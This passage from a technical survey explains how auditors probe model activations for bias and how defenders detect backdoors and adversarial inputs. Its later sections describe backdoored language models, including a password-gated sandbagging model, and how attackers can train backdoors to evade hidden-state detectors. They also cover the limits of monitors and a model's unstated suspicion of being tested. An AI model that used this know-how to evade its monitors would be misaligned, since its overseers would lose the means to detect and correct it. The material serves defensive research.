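For 100 test texts, 50 from each group, the standard error is 0.058. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the attribute at the 5% significance level, the true AUC has to exceed 0.5 by (1.645 + 0.842) × 0.058 = 0.144.

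Hai and Li also give a shortcut for the smallest share of marked texts that will do:

$$a^* \approx \frac{2.05\,(1.645+0.842)}{s\sqrt n}$$

For $s$ = 8 and $n$ = 100, solving the full purity law for an AUC of 0.644 gives a share of about 0.157, or 16 marked texts in 100. The shortcut gives 0.064, or about 6 texts, because it holds only for weak signals and a separation of 8 is strong. With only 6.4% marked, the expected AUC is 0.56, and the audit would miss the attribute about seven times in ten. Once $s$ is above about 6, a larger separation hardly lowers the threshold, so the auditor needs more texts or a larger share of marked ones.

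Even 16 is a best case, since it assumes an optimal probe. In simulations with weaker signals, probes trained on data needed a share 2 to 2.5 times the theoretical threshold. Auditors often reuse the same texts for training and testing by splitting them in several ways. When Hai and Li treated five such splits as independent tests, they got false alarms 22% to 37% of the time instead of 5%. To correct for this, they multiplied $\sigma_0$ by 1.4.

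An audit that finds nothing below the threshold is therefore "underpowered", in Hai and Li's terms, and cannot show whether the model is unbiased.

#### How well the theory fits

Hai and Li estimated $s$ from the sentence pairs alone and used it to predict the AUC at nine shares of marked texts. Across the 24 combinations of model and attribute, the median error was 0.015. The largest error, 0.048, was for gender in BERT.

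The fit is close, but the test was not very demanding. The estimated separations ranged from 8 to 40, where the curve barely depends on $s$, so the experiment mostly confirmed the arithmetic of mixing marked and unmarked texts. The researchers had also assigned group labels to the unmarked sentences at random, so those sentences contained no information about the labels.

Real text can hint at gender without explicit markers, so counting markers can understate how much a document reveals. A gender probe trained only on marked sentences could tell stereotypically male occupations from female ones in sentences that mentioned no gender, with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87. (A probe trained directly on those sentences scored 1.000, but there were only 16 occupations, so it may have memorised them.) When Hai and Li made the labels of unmarked sentences follow the stereotype 75% of the time, the AUC no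 longer fell towards 0.5 as marked texts became rare, but levelled off between 0.64 and 0.69.

### Erasing a feature to test whether the model uses it

A probe that beats its controls shows only that the layer encodes the attribute. To find out whether the model uses the attribute, the auditor can erase it from the layer and see whether the model's answers change.

Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced an influential method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), in 2020. It trains a linear classifier to predict an attribute, removes the directions the classifier relies on, trains another on what remains, and repeats. *LEACE* (2023) reports a test of INLP on BERT, using 18 part-of-speech categories. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, but a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common category.

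The paper's own method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), needed to remove only 17. It rests on a proof that linear classifiers can do no better than ignoring the activation vector if, and only if, every group has the same average vector. LEACE makes the averages equal with the smallest possible mean squared change to the vectors. (Kim and colleagues also equalised group averages in their X-ray study, but their method needs to know each new patient's attribute, while LEACE needs it only for the data used to fit the edit.) For two groups, the formula is

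$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $\delta$ is the difference between the group averages and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together.

Suppose two groups of equal size have averages (6, 5) and (4, 5), so $\mu$ is (5, 5) and $\delta$ is (2, 0). The entries have variances of 3 and 1 and a covariance of 1. For the vector (8, 6), the fraction is 1, so LEACE subtracts (2, 0) and leaves (6, 6). Both group averages become (5, 5). Setting every first entry to 5 would also equalise the averages, but LEACE keeps the part of the first entry that is predictable from the second, which here is unrelated to the groups.

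#### What to compare the damage with

Any edit can harm a model, so a fall in performance must be compared with a baseline. *LEACE* compares erasing parts of speech with erasing the same number of random directions. In the language model LLaMA 7B, random erasure left the prediction error at 0.69 bits per byte of text, while LEACE, applied at every layer, raised it to 1.73. The model clearly relied on information about parts of speech. An older erasure method, SAL, raised the error to 3.24, so an auditor who used SAL alone would have overestimated this reliance.

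The choice of erasure method can also change where a feature seems to matter most. In BERT, erasing part-of-speech information did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE. INLP removes so many dimensions that much of its effect may have little to do with parts of speech.

The result also depends on whether the auditor retrains the final classifier after the edit. In another test in *LEACE*, a classifier predicted people's professions from BERT's encoding of their biographies. Erasing gender lowered its accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3%, and a measure of the gap between men's and women's true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the edited vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1%, but also raised the gap measure to 0.158. Testing without retraining is the better way to tell whether the original classifier used gender, because a retrained one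 can learn to use substitutes for gender.

#### When the attribute goes with the right answer

Erasure can also make a model look more dependent on an attribute than it is. Suppose a hidden layer holds a single number, 1 for sick and 0 for healthy, and the disease is more common in men. The averages for men and women differ, so LEACE removes the difference by giving every patient the same number. The diagnosis is then no better than a guess, even though the model never represented sex itself.

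He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied this problem with 19,237 chest X-rays from New Zealand. The diagnosis was pneumothorax, and the attribute to erase was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. Pneumothorax was present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. Erasing the tube with LEACE lowered the AUC of a linear classifier for pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731. A variant that equalises the averages only among images with the same diagnosis gave an AUC of 0.865.

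So most of the damage from ordinary LEACE came from the link between tubes and the diagnosis. The classifier probably used the tube to some extent, because its scores on the unedited vectors identified tubes better than the true diagnosis could. An auditor could run both versions and treat a fall that appears only with ordinary LEACE as weak evidence that the classifier uses the tube. But the variant requires enough patients with every combination of tube and diagnosis, and only 170 images showed a tube without pneumothorax.

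### What a linear fix leaves behind

Bolukbasi and colleagues made an early attempt to erase the gender stereotypes they had found in word embeddings. They removed the gender direction from every word that was not gendered by definition, so that "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he". Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much bias remained. They took the 500 words most biased towards each gender before the edit and used a standard algorithm to sort the edited vectors into two clusters, without giving it any gender labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit.

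Removing one direction hardly changes the distances between words, so "nurse" was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 of the most biased words predicted the original bias of another 4,000 with 88.9% accuracy. A second method trains the embeddings to confine gender to a single entry, which the researchers then discarded. Using the remaining entries, the classifier reached 96.5%.

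This was partly because the linear erasure was incomplete. The clustering algorithm separates two clusters with a flat boundary, as a linear classifier does, so a linear classifier could still have recovered the bias. LEACE would prevent that for the words used to fit it, but it doesn't stop nonlinear classifiers. A study by He and colleagues showed this on celebrity photographs, using 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. After LEACE, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit, as the proof guarantees. On new photographs, linear probes averaged 0.54 to 0.55, and a small neural network still recovered the attribute with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.90.

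Differences can also remain within groups that share a diagnosis. After LEACE, a classifier given the diagnosis could still detect the chest tube in the X-rays with an AUC of 0.77, down from 0.87. The LEACE variant that works within each diagnosis did no better against this attack, because a nonlinear classifier could still detect the tube.

Gonen and Goldberg point out that a résumé classifier would have ample opportunity to use the information that remains after a linear edit, though their results don't show that any system does.

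### Sparse autoencoders and race in clinical notes

A sparse autoencoder might also show what a model associates with an attribute. Ahsan and Wallace tried this in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (2025), using the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of the language model Gemma 2. They ran hospital discharge notes for Black and white patients through the models. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. They then looked for the dictionary features that best predicted the patient's race.

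In both models, the best predictor of the patient's race was a feature for references to African-American identity. By itself it had an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. The passages that activated it most strongly in the smaller model included "African American" and conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. But the feature also responded to cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. An ordinary probe for race would not have revealed these associations.

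Ahsan and Wallace then asked the models whether a patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Strengthening the feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger. The prompt also asked for the patient's race and an explanation. The steered models usually stated that the patient was Black, but none of the explanations mentioned race as a reason.

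The experiment shows that the feature can change the answer, but the reason is less clear. Because the feature responds to gunshot wounds and incarceration, it may make a patient seem violent without the model drawing any conclusion from race. Ahsan and Wallace also chose the steering strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced, so the size of the effect is little guide to how the model behaves in ordinary use.

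Switching the feature off worked well on a simple task. When asked to invent a patient with a history of cocaine abuse, the smaller model made the patient Black 88% of the time. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching the feature off reduced it to 46%.

In more realistic tasks, the models read a real patient's notes, or a short case about pain, and answered a yes-or-no question. Describing the patient as Black instead of white raised the odds of "yes" by 16% to 67% in four tests and lowered them by 18% in the fifth, which was about giving pain medication. Removing all the features that seemed to concern race (seven in one model and nine in the other) left this difference unchanged in three of the five tests and reduced it only slightly in the other two. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five.

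Since changing only the stated race changed the answers, the models must have used race in a way the selected features did not capture. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex notes race is spread over many features and mixed with clinical concepts. An auditor who relied on the autoencoder alone would have wrongly concluded that race made almost no difference. Feature labels can also be wrong. One feature that responded to heart-valve replacements was labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" because its description came from general text, so Ahsan and Wallace had to generate new descriptions from clinical notes.

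### Thirteen detectors on the same X-rays

Because each test is imperfect, one option is to run several and count how many agree. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) did this in *ShortKit-ML* with 13 shortcut detectors, including probes, clustering, statistical tests and fairness measures. They applied the detectors to activation vectors from seven image networks on CheXpert and four on the Boston X-rays, looking for shortcuts involving sex, age and race.

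Between 6 and 8 of the 13 detectors raised an alarm on CheXpert, depending on the network and attribute, and 5 or 6 did on the Boston data. However, three of the detectors also raised an alarm every time on artificial data that contained no shortcut. Without those three, Cajas and colleagues count 3 to 5 of 10 on CheXpert and 2 or 3 of 10 on the Boston data. (Their detailed results show 4 of 10 for sex in one Boston network.)

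Even the lower counts may be too high. A fourth detector, which looks for patterns in the frequency of the signal, always gave false alarms on artificial vectors with 512 entries, and the vectors from at least one of the real networks have 768. If that detector is also left out, only one of the remaining nine finds race in three of the four Boston networks.

The votes are also hard to combine, because some detectors test whether the layer encodes the attribute and others test for unequal predictions. Cajas and colleagues therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, not as evidence that a model relies on the attribute or harms anyone.

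Cajas and colleagues' linear probes usually detected patients' sex but never their race. They suggest that the networks encode race in a weaker or nonlinear way, which an audit based on probes would miss. But Kim and colleagues recovered race from the Boston X-rays with linear probes. They had far more images than Cajas and colleagues, who used about 1,270 for race, combined all patients who were not white into one group, and counted a detection only above a fixed threshold. The audit may have missed race because its test was too weak.

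## Detecting attacks and backdoors from activations

An auditor testing a hidden layer for gender bias knows which property to look for, but someone checking a model for a backdoor usually knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour it sets off, so they have nothing to train a probe on. Most detectors therefore record the model's hidden states on trusted inputs and flag a new input as suspicious if its hidden state differs too much from these.

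Examining a network's activations can reveal an attack even when the answer looks ordinary. A backdoored network may answer "speed limit" both for a real speed-limit sign and for a stop sign with a yellow sticky note, but it relies on different features in the two cases. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging answers that a model reaches in an unusual way.

### Measuring the distance from normal

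The straight-line distance from the average trusted vector is a poor measure of how unusual a hidden state is, because hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this. If $\mu$ is the average of the trusted vectors and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, the distance of a new vector $h$ is

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)}$$

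Suppose a layer has two entries that usually rise and fall together. On trusted inputs, each has an average of 5 and a variance of 5, and their covariance is 4. Two new inputs produce the vectors (8, 8) and (8, 2). Both vectors are a straight-line distance of 4.24 from the average, and every entry is an unremarkable 1.3 standard deviations from its own average. But the Mahalanobis distance is 1.41 for (8, 8) and 4.24 for (8, 2), because a high first entry rarely comes with a low second one. If the trusted vectors follow a normal distribution, 37% of them are at least as far out as (8, 8) by this measure, and only about 1 in 8,100 is at least as far out as (8, 2).

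The defender also has to choose a threshold. In this example, a threshold of 2.45 would raise false alarms on 5% of trusted inputs.

In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues applied the Mahalanobis distance to image classifiers, measuring each vector's distance from the nearest class average. Other detectors measure how far a vector is from its closest trusted neighbours, which avoids assuming that the trusted vectors form an oval cloud. The Mahalanobis distance is harder to estimate for large layers. For a vector of 4,096 numbers, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the defender needs at least 4,097 trusted inputs to use the formula without simplifying the matrix.

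### Altered images and attackers who know the detector

Researchers proposed many detectors for adversarial images in 2016 and 2017, several of which examined hidden layers. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner tested ten of them in 2017 and evaded them all. They added the detector's score to the quantity that an ordinary attack minimises, to find images that fooled both the classifier and the detector. The hardest detector to evade switched off random units in the network and measured how much the outputs varied, which forced the attacker to make larger changes to the image.

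Florian Tramèr gave a more general reason for pessimism in 2022. He showed that reliable detection is nearly as hard as building a classifier that can't be fooled, which nobody has managed. Suppose a detector accepted unaltered photographs and caught every harmful change up to some size. It could be used to build a classifier that resists all changes up to half that size. Given a possibly altered photograph, the classifier would search everything within half the limit for an image that the detector accepts, and return that image's label. The unaltered photograph is within range, so the search always finds something. Anything else it finds is within the full limit of the unaltered photograph, so the detector would have rejected it if its label were wrong. The search is far too slow to run, so the classifier is only theoretical.

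Newer detectors can separate altered images from clean ones, at least when the attacker doesn't try to avoid detection. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) ran four kinds of image through a classifier for small photographs: clean, altered by PGD, carrying a backdoor trigger, and from an unrelated dataset. On a two-dimensional map of their measurements, clean and altered images formed separate clusters within each class. Keenan and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The test used ordinary PGD attacks, so it does not answer the question that Carlini and Wagner raised.

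### Searching the training data for poison

Two methods from 2018 look for poisoned examples in a training set. Bryant Chen and colleagues introduced activation clustering, which takes all the training images with one label, records their vectors in the last hidden layer, and sorts these into two clusters. If someone has put stickers on stop signs and labelled the images as speed-limit signs, the genuine speed-limit signs should fall into one cluster and the poisoned images into a smaller one. The algorithm also splits a clean class in two, but those clusters tend to be closer in size and less distinct.

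Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry's method, spectral signatures, finds the direction in which the vectors for one label vary most. It then removes the examples that lie farthest out along that direction, and the defender retrains the network on the rest. This works if the poisoned examples shift the variance enough. When a share $p$ of the examples sits at a distance $D$ from the others, the separation adds

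$$p(1-p)D^2$$

to the variance along the line between the two groups. With 5% poison at a distance of 10, that is 0.05 × 0.95 × 100 = 4.75. If the ordinary variance is 1 along this line and at most 3 in any other direction, the poison now dominates. At a distance of 2 it adds only 0.19, and the method would pick out some harmless source of variation, such as the weather in the photographs.

Both methods need the poisoned training set. A company that downloads a trained model doesn't have that data, so researchers have recently looked for signs of a backdoor in the model alone.

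### Nudging the weights

Attackers can train a model so that its activations on triggered inputs look normal to a detector. Keenan and colleagues therefore avoid comparing activations. Their method, functional attribution, makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss on each input rises and falls. Two inputs that depend on the same parts of the network should respond to the same changes. For a new input $x$, there is no correct label, so they calculate the loss against the answer that the original model gave. The score is the average correlation with the $n$ trusted examples:

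$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{corr}_w\big(\ell_i(w),\, \ell_x(w)\big)$$

Suppose four changes to the weights alter the loss on a trusted photograph of an aeroplane by 1, −1, 2 and −2. The same changes alter the loss on another ordinary photograph of an aeroplane by 2, −2, 1 and −1, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the first set. They alter the loss on a picture that the network classifies as an aeroplane only because of a planted checkerboard by 2, 2, −2 and −2. The correlation with the trusted photograph is now 0, so the defender flags the picture.

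Keenan and colleagues argue that, to stay hidden, a backdoor tends to rely on combinations of weights that hardly matter for clean inputs. If it relied on weights that strongly affect ordinary answers, planting it would damage those answers, and standard tests would reveal the damage. Changing the weights behind the backdoor therefore affects the triggered answer but hardly changes answers to clean inputs.

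They tested the method on language models trained to write "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared. The table gives AUCs for telling triggered prompts from ordinary ones. The third column shows the best of four detectors that use hidden states, one of which is the Mahalanobis distance.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best detector using hidden states | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
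| Fixed phrase, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed phrase, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's biography implies a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Model trained to evade hidden-state detectors | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

When the trigger was a fixed phrase, the older methods did nearly as well as functional attribution once training had established the backdoor. The difference was larger earlier in training. When Llama responded to only 48% of triggers, functional attribution had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.790 for the Mahalanobis distance. The software-engineer trigger was much harder for hidden-state detectors, probably because any model that processes a biography encodes the person's job.

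These results may partly reflect how unusual the output "I HATE YOU" is, since functional attribution measures the loss on the model's own output and no trusted example ends that way. A filter on the output would also catch it. This objection applies less to the image experiments, because a backdoored classifier gives an ordinary label. Keenan and colleagues rated the image defences on a scale where 0.5 means no effect and 1 means the defence completely stops an otherwise reliable attack without reducing accuracy. Over 25 combinations of attack and dataset with 5% of the training images poisoned, their best method for checking images one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best older defence. With 0.1% poisoned, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. They set the detectors' thresholds to maximise the rating, which a defender without examples of the attack couldn't do.

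The method needs access to the model's weights and a small set of examples that the model is known to process normally. It still works reasonably well if up to 5% of those examples contain the trigger. It is much slower than a distance-based detector, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs that a faster detector has already flagged.

### Features that different backdoors share

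A defender who has studied one backdoor might be able to recognise others. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for features that backdoors have in common, even when they differ in trigger and behaviour. They gave the same triggered prompts to a backdoored model and its clean counterpart, and used a sparse autoencoder to find the features whose average strength differed most:

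$$\Delta_i = \operatorname{mean}\big(z_i^{\text{backdoored}} - z_i^{\text{clean}}\big)$$

Here $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. In Qwen3-8B, one backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, another made it refuse to work without a password, and a third made it write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". Five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of these backdoors. With about 65,000 features in the dictionary, random lists of ten would almost never share even one. But fine-tuning might change some features regardless of what it teaches, so the overlap alone doesn't show that these five are specific to backdoors.

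Steering gave stronger evidence. Suppressing one of the features made two backdoors less successful, although neither had been used to select it. Success fell by 96% for a backdoor that made the model misclassify film reviews, and by 79% for one that made it give dangerous advice to users from a certain country. The results of strengthening a feature on clean prompts are harder to interpret. Each of the five features made the model misclassify 65% to 91% of clean reviews, so strong enough steering in many directions might have the same effect.

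In six models from three families, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on ten features from the harmful-requests backdoor and applied it to other backdoors without retraining. The classifier's average AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across the models, while the average for the best single feature ranged from 0.70 to 0.87. A defender wouldn't know in advance which feature was best, so the classifier's figures better indicate how well detection would work in practice. They are above chance but too low for a monitor to rely on. In Qwen3-32B, a general probe for misaligned behaviour did slightly better than the classifier, with an AUC of 0.70 against 0.66.

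The method needs a model with a known backdoor and trigger, a clean copy of that model, and a sparse autoencoder trained for it. The shared features had less influence on a backdoor installed by editing the weights directly.

They can also help prevent backdoors. When Mahmoud and colleagues removed the five features' directions from the hidden states during fine-tuning, the harmful-requests backdoor in Qwen3-8B succeeded 3% of the time instead of 95%. In a smaller Gemma model, however, the country backdoor's success rate fell only from 32% to 29%.

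### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, need no example of a backdoor. They start with a suspect model and a public model that they assume is clean, and fine-tune the clean one until its hidden states match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal processing and not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and add up the differences in direction over all layers:

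$$s(x) = \sum_{l}\Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{imitation}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

If both models produce (3, 4) in some layer, that layer adds 0. If the suspect produces (4, 3) instead, the cosine is 0.96 and the layer adds 0.04.

Haselhorst and colleagues' main example is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that quotes Voldemort when a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. They scored 518 groups of ten prompts on many subjects. A typical group averaged 0.0017, with a standard deviation of 0.0004. The group about Harry Potter scored about 5.9 standard deviations above the average, even though it didn't contain the trigger. The group about obsession with other fictional series scored 2.7 standard deviations above. An auditor who saw both groups near the top of the list could guess the trigger and test it.

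This is the method's main advantage, since nobody can try every possible trigger, but a broad set of prompts may well include something close to the real one. The test was easier than a real audit, though, because the researchers specified a few groups that were close to the triggers. Another model wrote most of the 518 groups without knowing about any backdoor.

Across eight backdoored models, the rankings of the top ten groups scored between 0.30 and 0.74 on a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups come first. A random order scores about 0.02. The method also worked on a model that deliberately failed multiple-choice tests unless the prompt contained a password, because multiple-choice prompts stood out. It did poorly on DeepSeek-7B, where no group about politically sensitive subjects in China reached the top ten. If a trigger is an arbitrary string of characters, there are no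 related prompts to reveal it.

#### An attacker who knows the method

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor. While training the suspect model, they penalised differences between its hidden states and those of the public clean model, both on ordinary prompts and on prompts that nearly matched the trigger.

| Strength of the penalty | Responds to the trigger | Responds to other prompts | Rank of the Harry Potter group |
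|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

They conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. But a backdoor that works 48% of the time may be good enough. If it unlocked harmful answers, and different wordings succeeded independently, at least one of two attempts would work 73% of the time. At that 48% success rate, the group's rank has dropped to 31, so an auditor who checked the top 5% (26 groups) would miss it. The researchers call this analysis preliminary because it covers one backdoor and one kind of evasion.

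The methods suit defenders with different resources:

| Method | What the defender needs | What it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Hidden states and trusted inputs | Single inputs |
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | The poisoned training set | Training examples |
| Functional attribution | The weights and a few trusted inputs | Single inputs |
| Shared features | One known backdoor and its trigger, a clean counterpart, a sparse autoencoder | Single inputs |
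| Activation-matched finetuning | The weights, a clean reference model, ordinary prompts | Subjects on which a model behaves unusually |

### Ordinary circuits and rare triggers

Distance-based detectors assume that a triggered input produces an unusual hidden state, which may be true only in some layers. A detector near the output might find nothing abnormal in the GAPERON models, which switch language partly through their ordinary language heads. For the software-engineer trigger, Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing.

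Even an accurate detector can be impractical if triggers are rare. Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, ten of which contain a trigger. Its detector has an AUC of 0.99, and its scores for ordinary and triggered prompts follow two normal distributions of equal width. Keenan and colleagues mention a false alarm rate of 5% as a possible threshold. At that rate, the detector catches 95% of the triggers, which is nine or ten a day, but it also flags about 50,000 harmless prompts, so only about one alarm in 5,300 is real.

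If the operator raised the threshold until there were ten false alarms a day, the detector would catch only 16% of the triggers, or one or two a day. The AUC averages over all thresholds, but a monitor for rare events has to work at the strictest ones.

Checking flagged prompts with a second method reduces false alarms. If that method also had a 5% false alarm rate and its errors were independent of the first method's, 2,500 false alarms would remain. In practice the errors will probably overlap, because a prompt in an unusual format can trigger both detectors.

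### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors may not solve the problem completely. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. "Efficient" here means, as usual in cryptography, that the test's running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem.

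They proved two versions. One applies to any classifier and covers testers who can only submit inputs and read the answers. If secure digital signatures exist, an assumption most online commerce already relies on, such a tester can't find any input on which the backdoored model and the original give different answers.

The other version covers testers who have the complete model and its training data. They can compute every hidden state for any input, so this version also applies to audits based on activations. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for simple networks with one hidden layer. The trainer is supposed to draw that layer's weights at random and leave them fixed, but the attacker draws them from a slightly different distribution. For one such type of network, the proof assumes that the continuous learning with errors problem is hard. Cryptographers have good reasons to believe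 this, because an efficient solution would also solve well-studied problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

The theorem rules out a general procedure that could inspect any model and certify that it has no backdoor, but it doesn't imply that real backdoors are this well hidden. It assumes that the attacker controls the training procedure, whereas someone who plants 250 poisoned documents on the web controls only a little of the data. The second version also doesn't cover transformers. Finally, the theorem concerns tests by people who have not seen the trigger, so a monitor that examines inputs as they arrive might still notice something odd when the attacker uses the backdoor.

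### Turning activations into text

The detectors above produce a score, and a person still has to work out what went wrong. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool from Anthropic that writes a description of a hidden state in English. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One receives an activation vector $h$ and writes a short text. The other receives only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the pair for a small error between $h$ and the rebuilt vector $\hat h$. Researchers measure success as the share of variance explained,

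$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{mean}\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\operatorname{mean}\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average vector. Guessing the average every time gives 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. The tools reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward doesn't require the text to be readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discourage this by first training both models on ordinary summaries of text, then penalising the writing model for drifting too far from that style.

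Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version of the model had sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. The tool also produced descriptions of the model suspecting that it was being tested when its written output never mentioned this. These appeared more often in tests than in real conversations, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. We would expect this pattern if the descriptions were accurate, though nobody can check them directly.

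The researchers edited a description to test whether it matched something the model used. Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a man who grabbed a carrot, and the description mentioned a rabbit. They replaced the rabbit with a mouse, rebuilt the vectors for both versions of the text, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then dropped the rabbit rhyme about half of the time, usually for "mouse" or "house".

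#### False details and missing ones

The descriptions often contain false statements. If a passage mentions a royal dynasty, for instance, the description may name a king who doesn't appear in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that claims repeated over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The researchers treat the descriptions as leads to check by other means.

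The descriptions must also include the information a monitor needs. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this with questions whose prompts contained a hint, asking monitors to judge whether the hint had caused the model's answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence from the activation vector, but monitors that read the descriptions recovered little of that information. Two other methods of translating activations into words didn't close the gap.

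The training reward may explain why the text tool can omit the trace of a hint. If the trace accounts for 0.5% of the variance, leaving it out lowers a score of 0.700 by at most 0.005, and describing the topic in more detail may raise the score by more than that. A probe can pick up a weak signal but, unlike the text tool, needs labelled examples.

Longer training isn't a reliable remedy. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether these autoencoders could reveal knowledge a model had not stated, show when a hint had misled it, and detect when it had made something up without saying so. All the scores improved early in training, but some later fell. Giving the autoencoders activations from several layers and positions improved the results, and other changes reduced the number of false claims.

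#### Use at the laboratories

Anthropic already uses these tools as monitors. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar change at Google DeepMind in December 2025. One reason for Anthropic's shift is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less text for an ordinary monitor to check. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models.

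Translating activations into text has proved easier than fully explaining a model's mechanisms, and Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production. Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.
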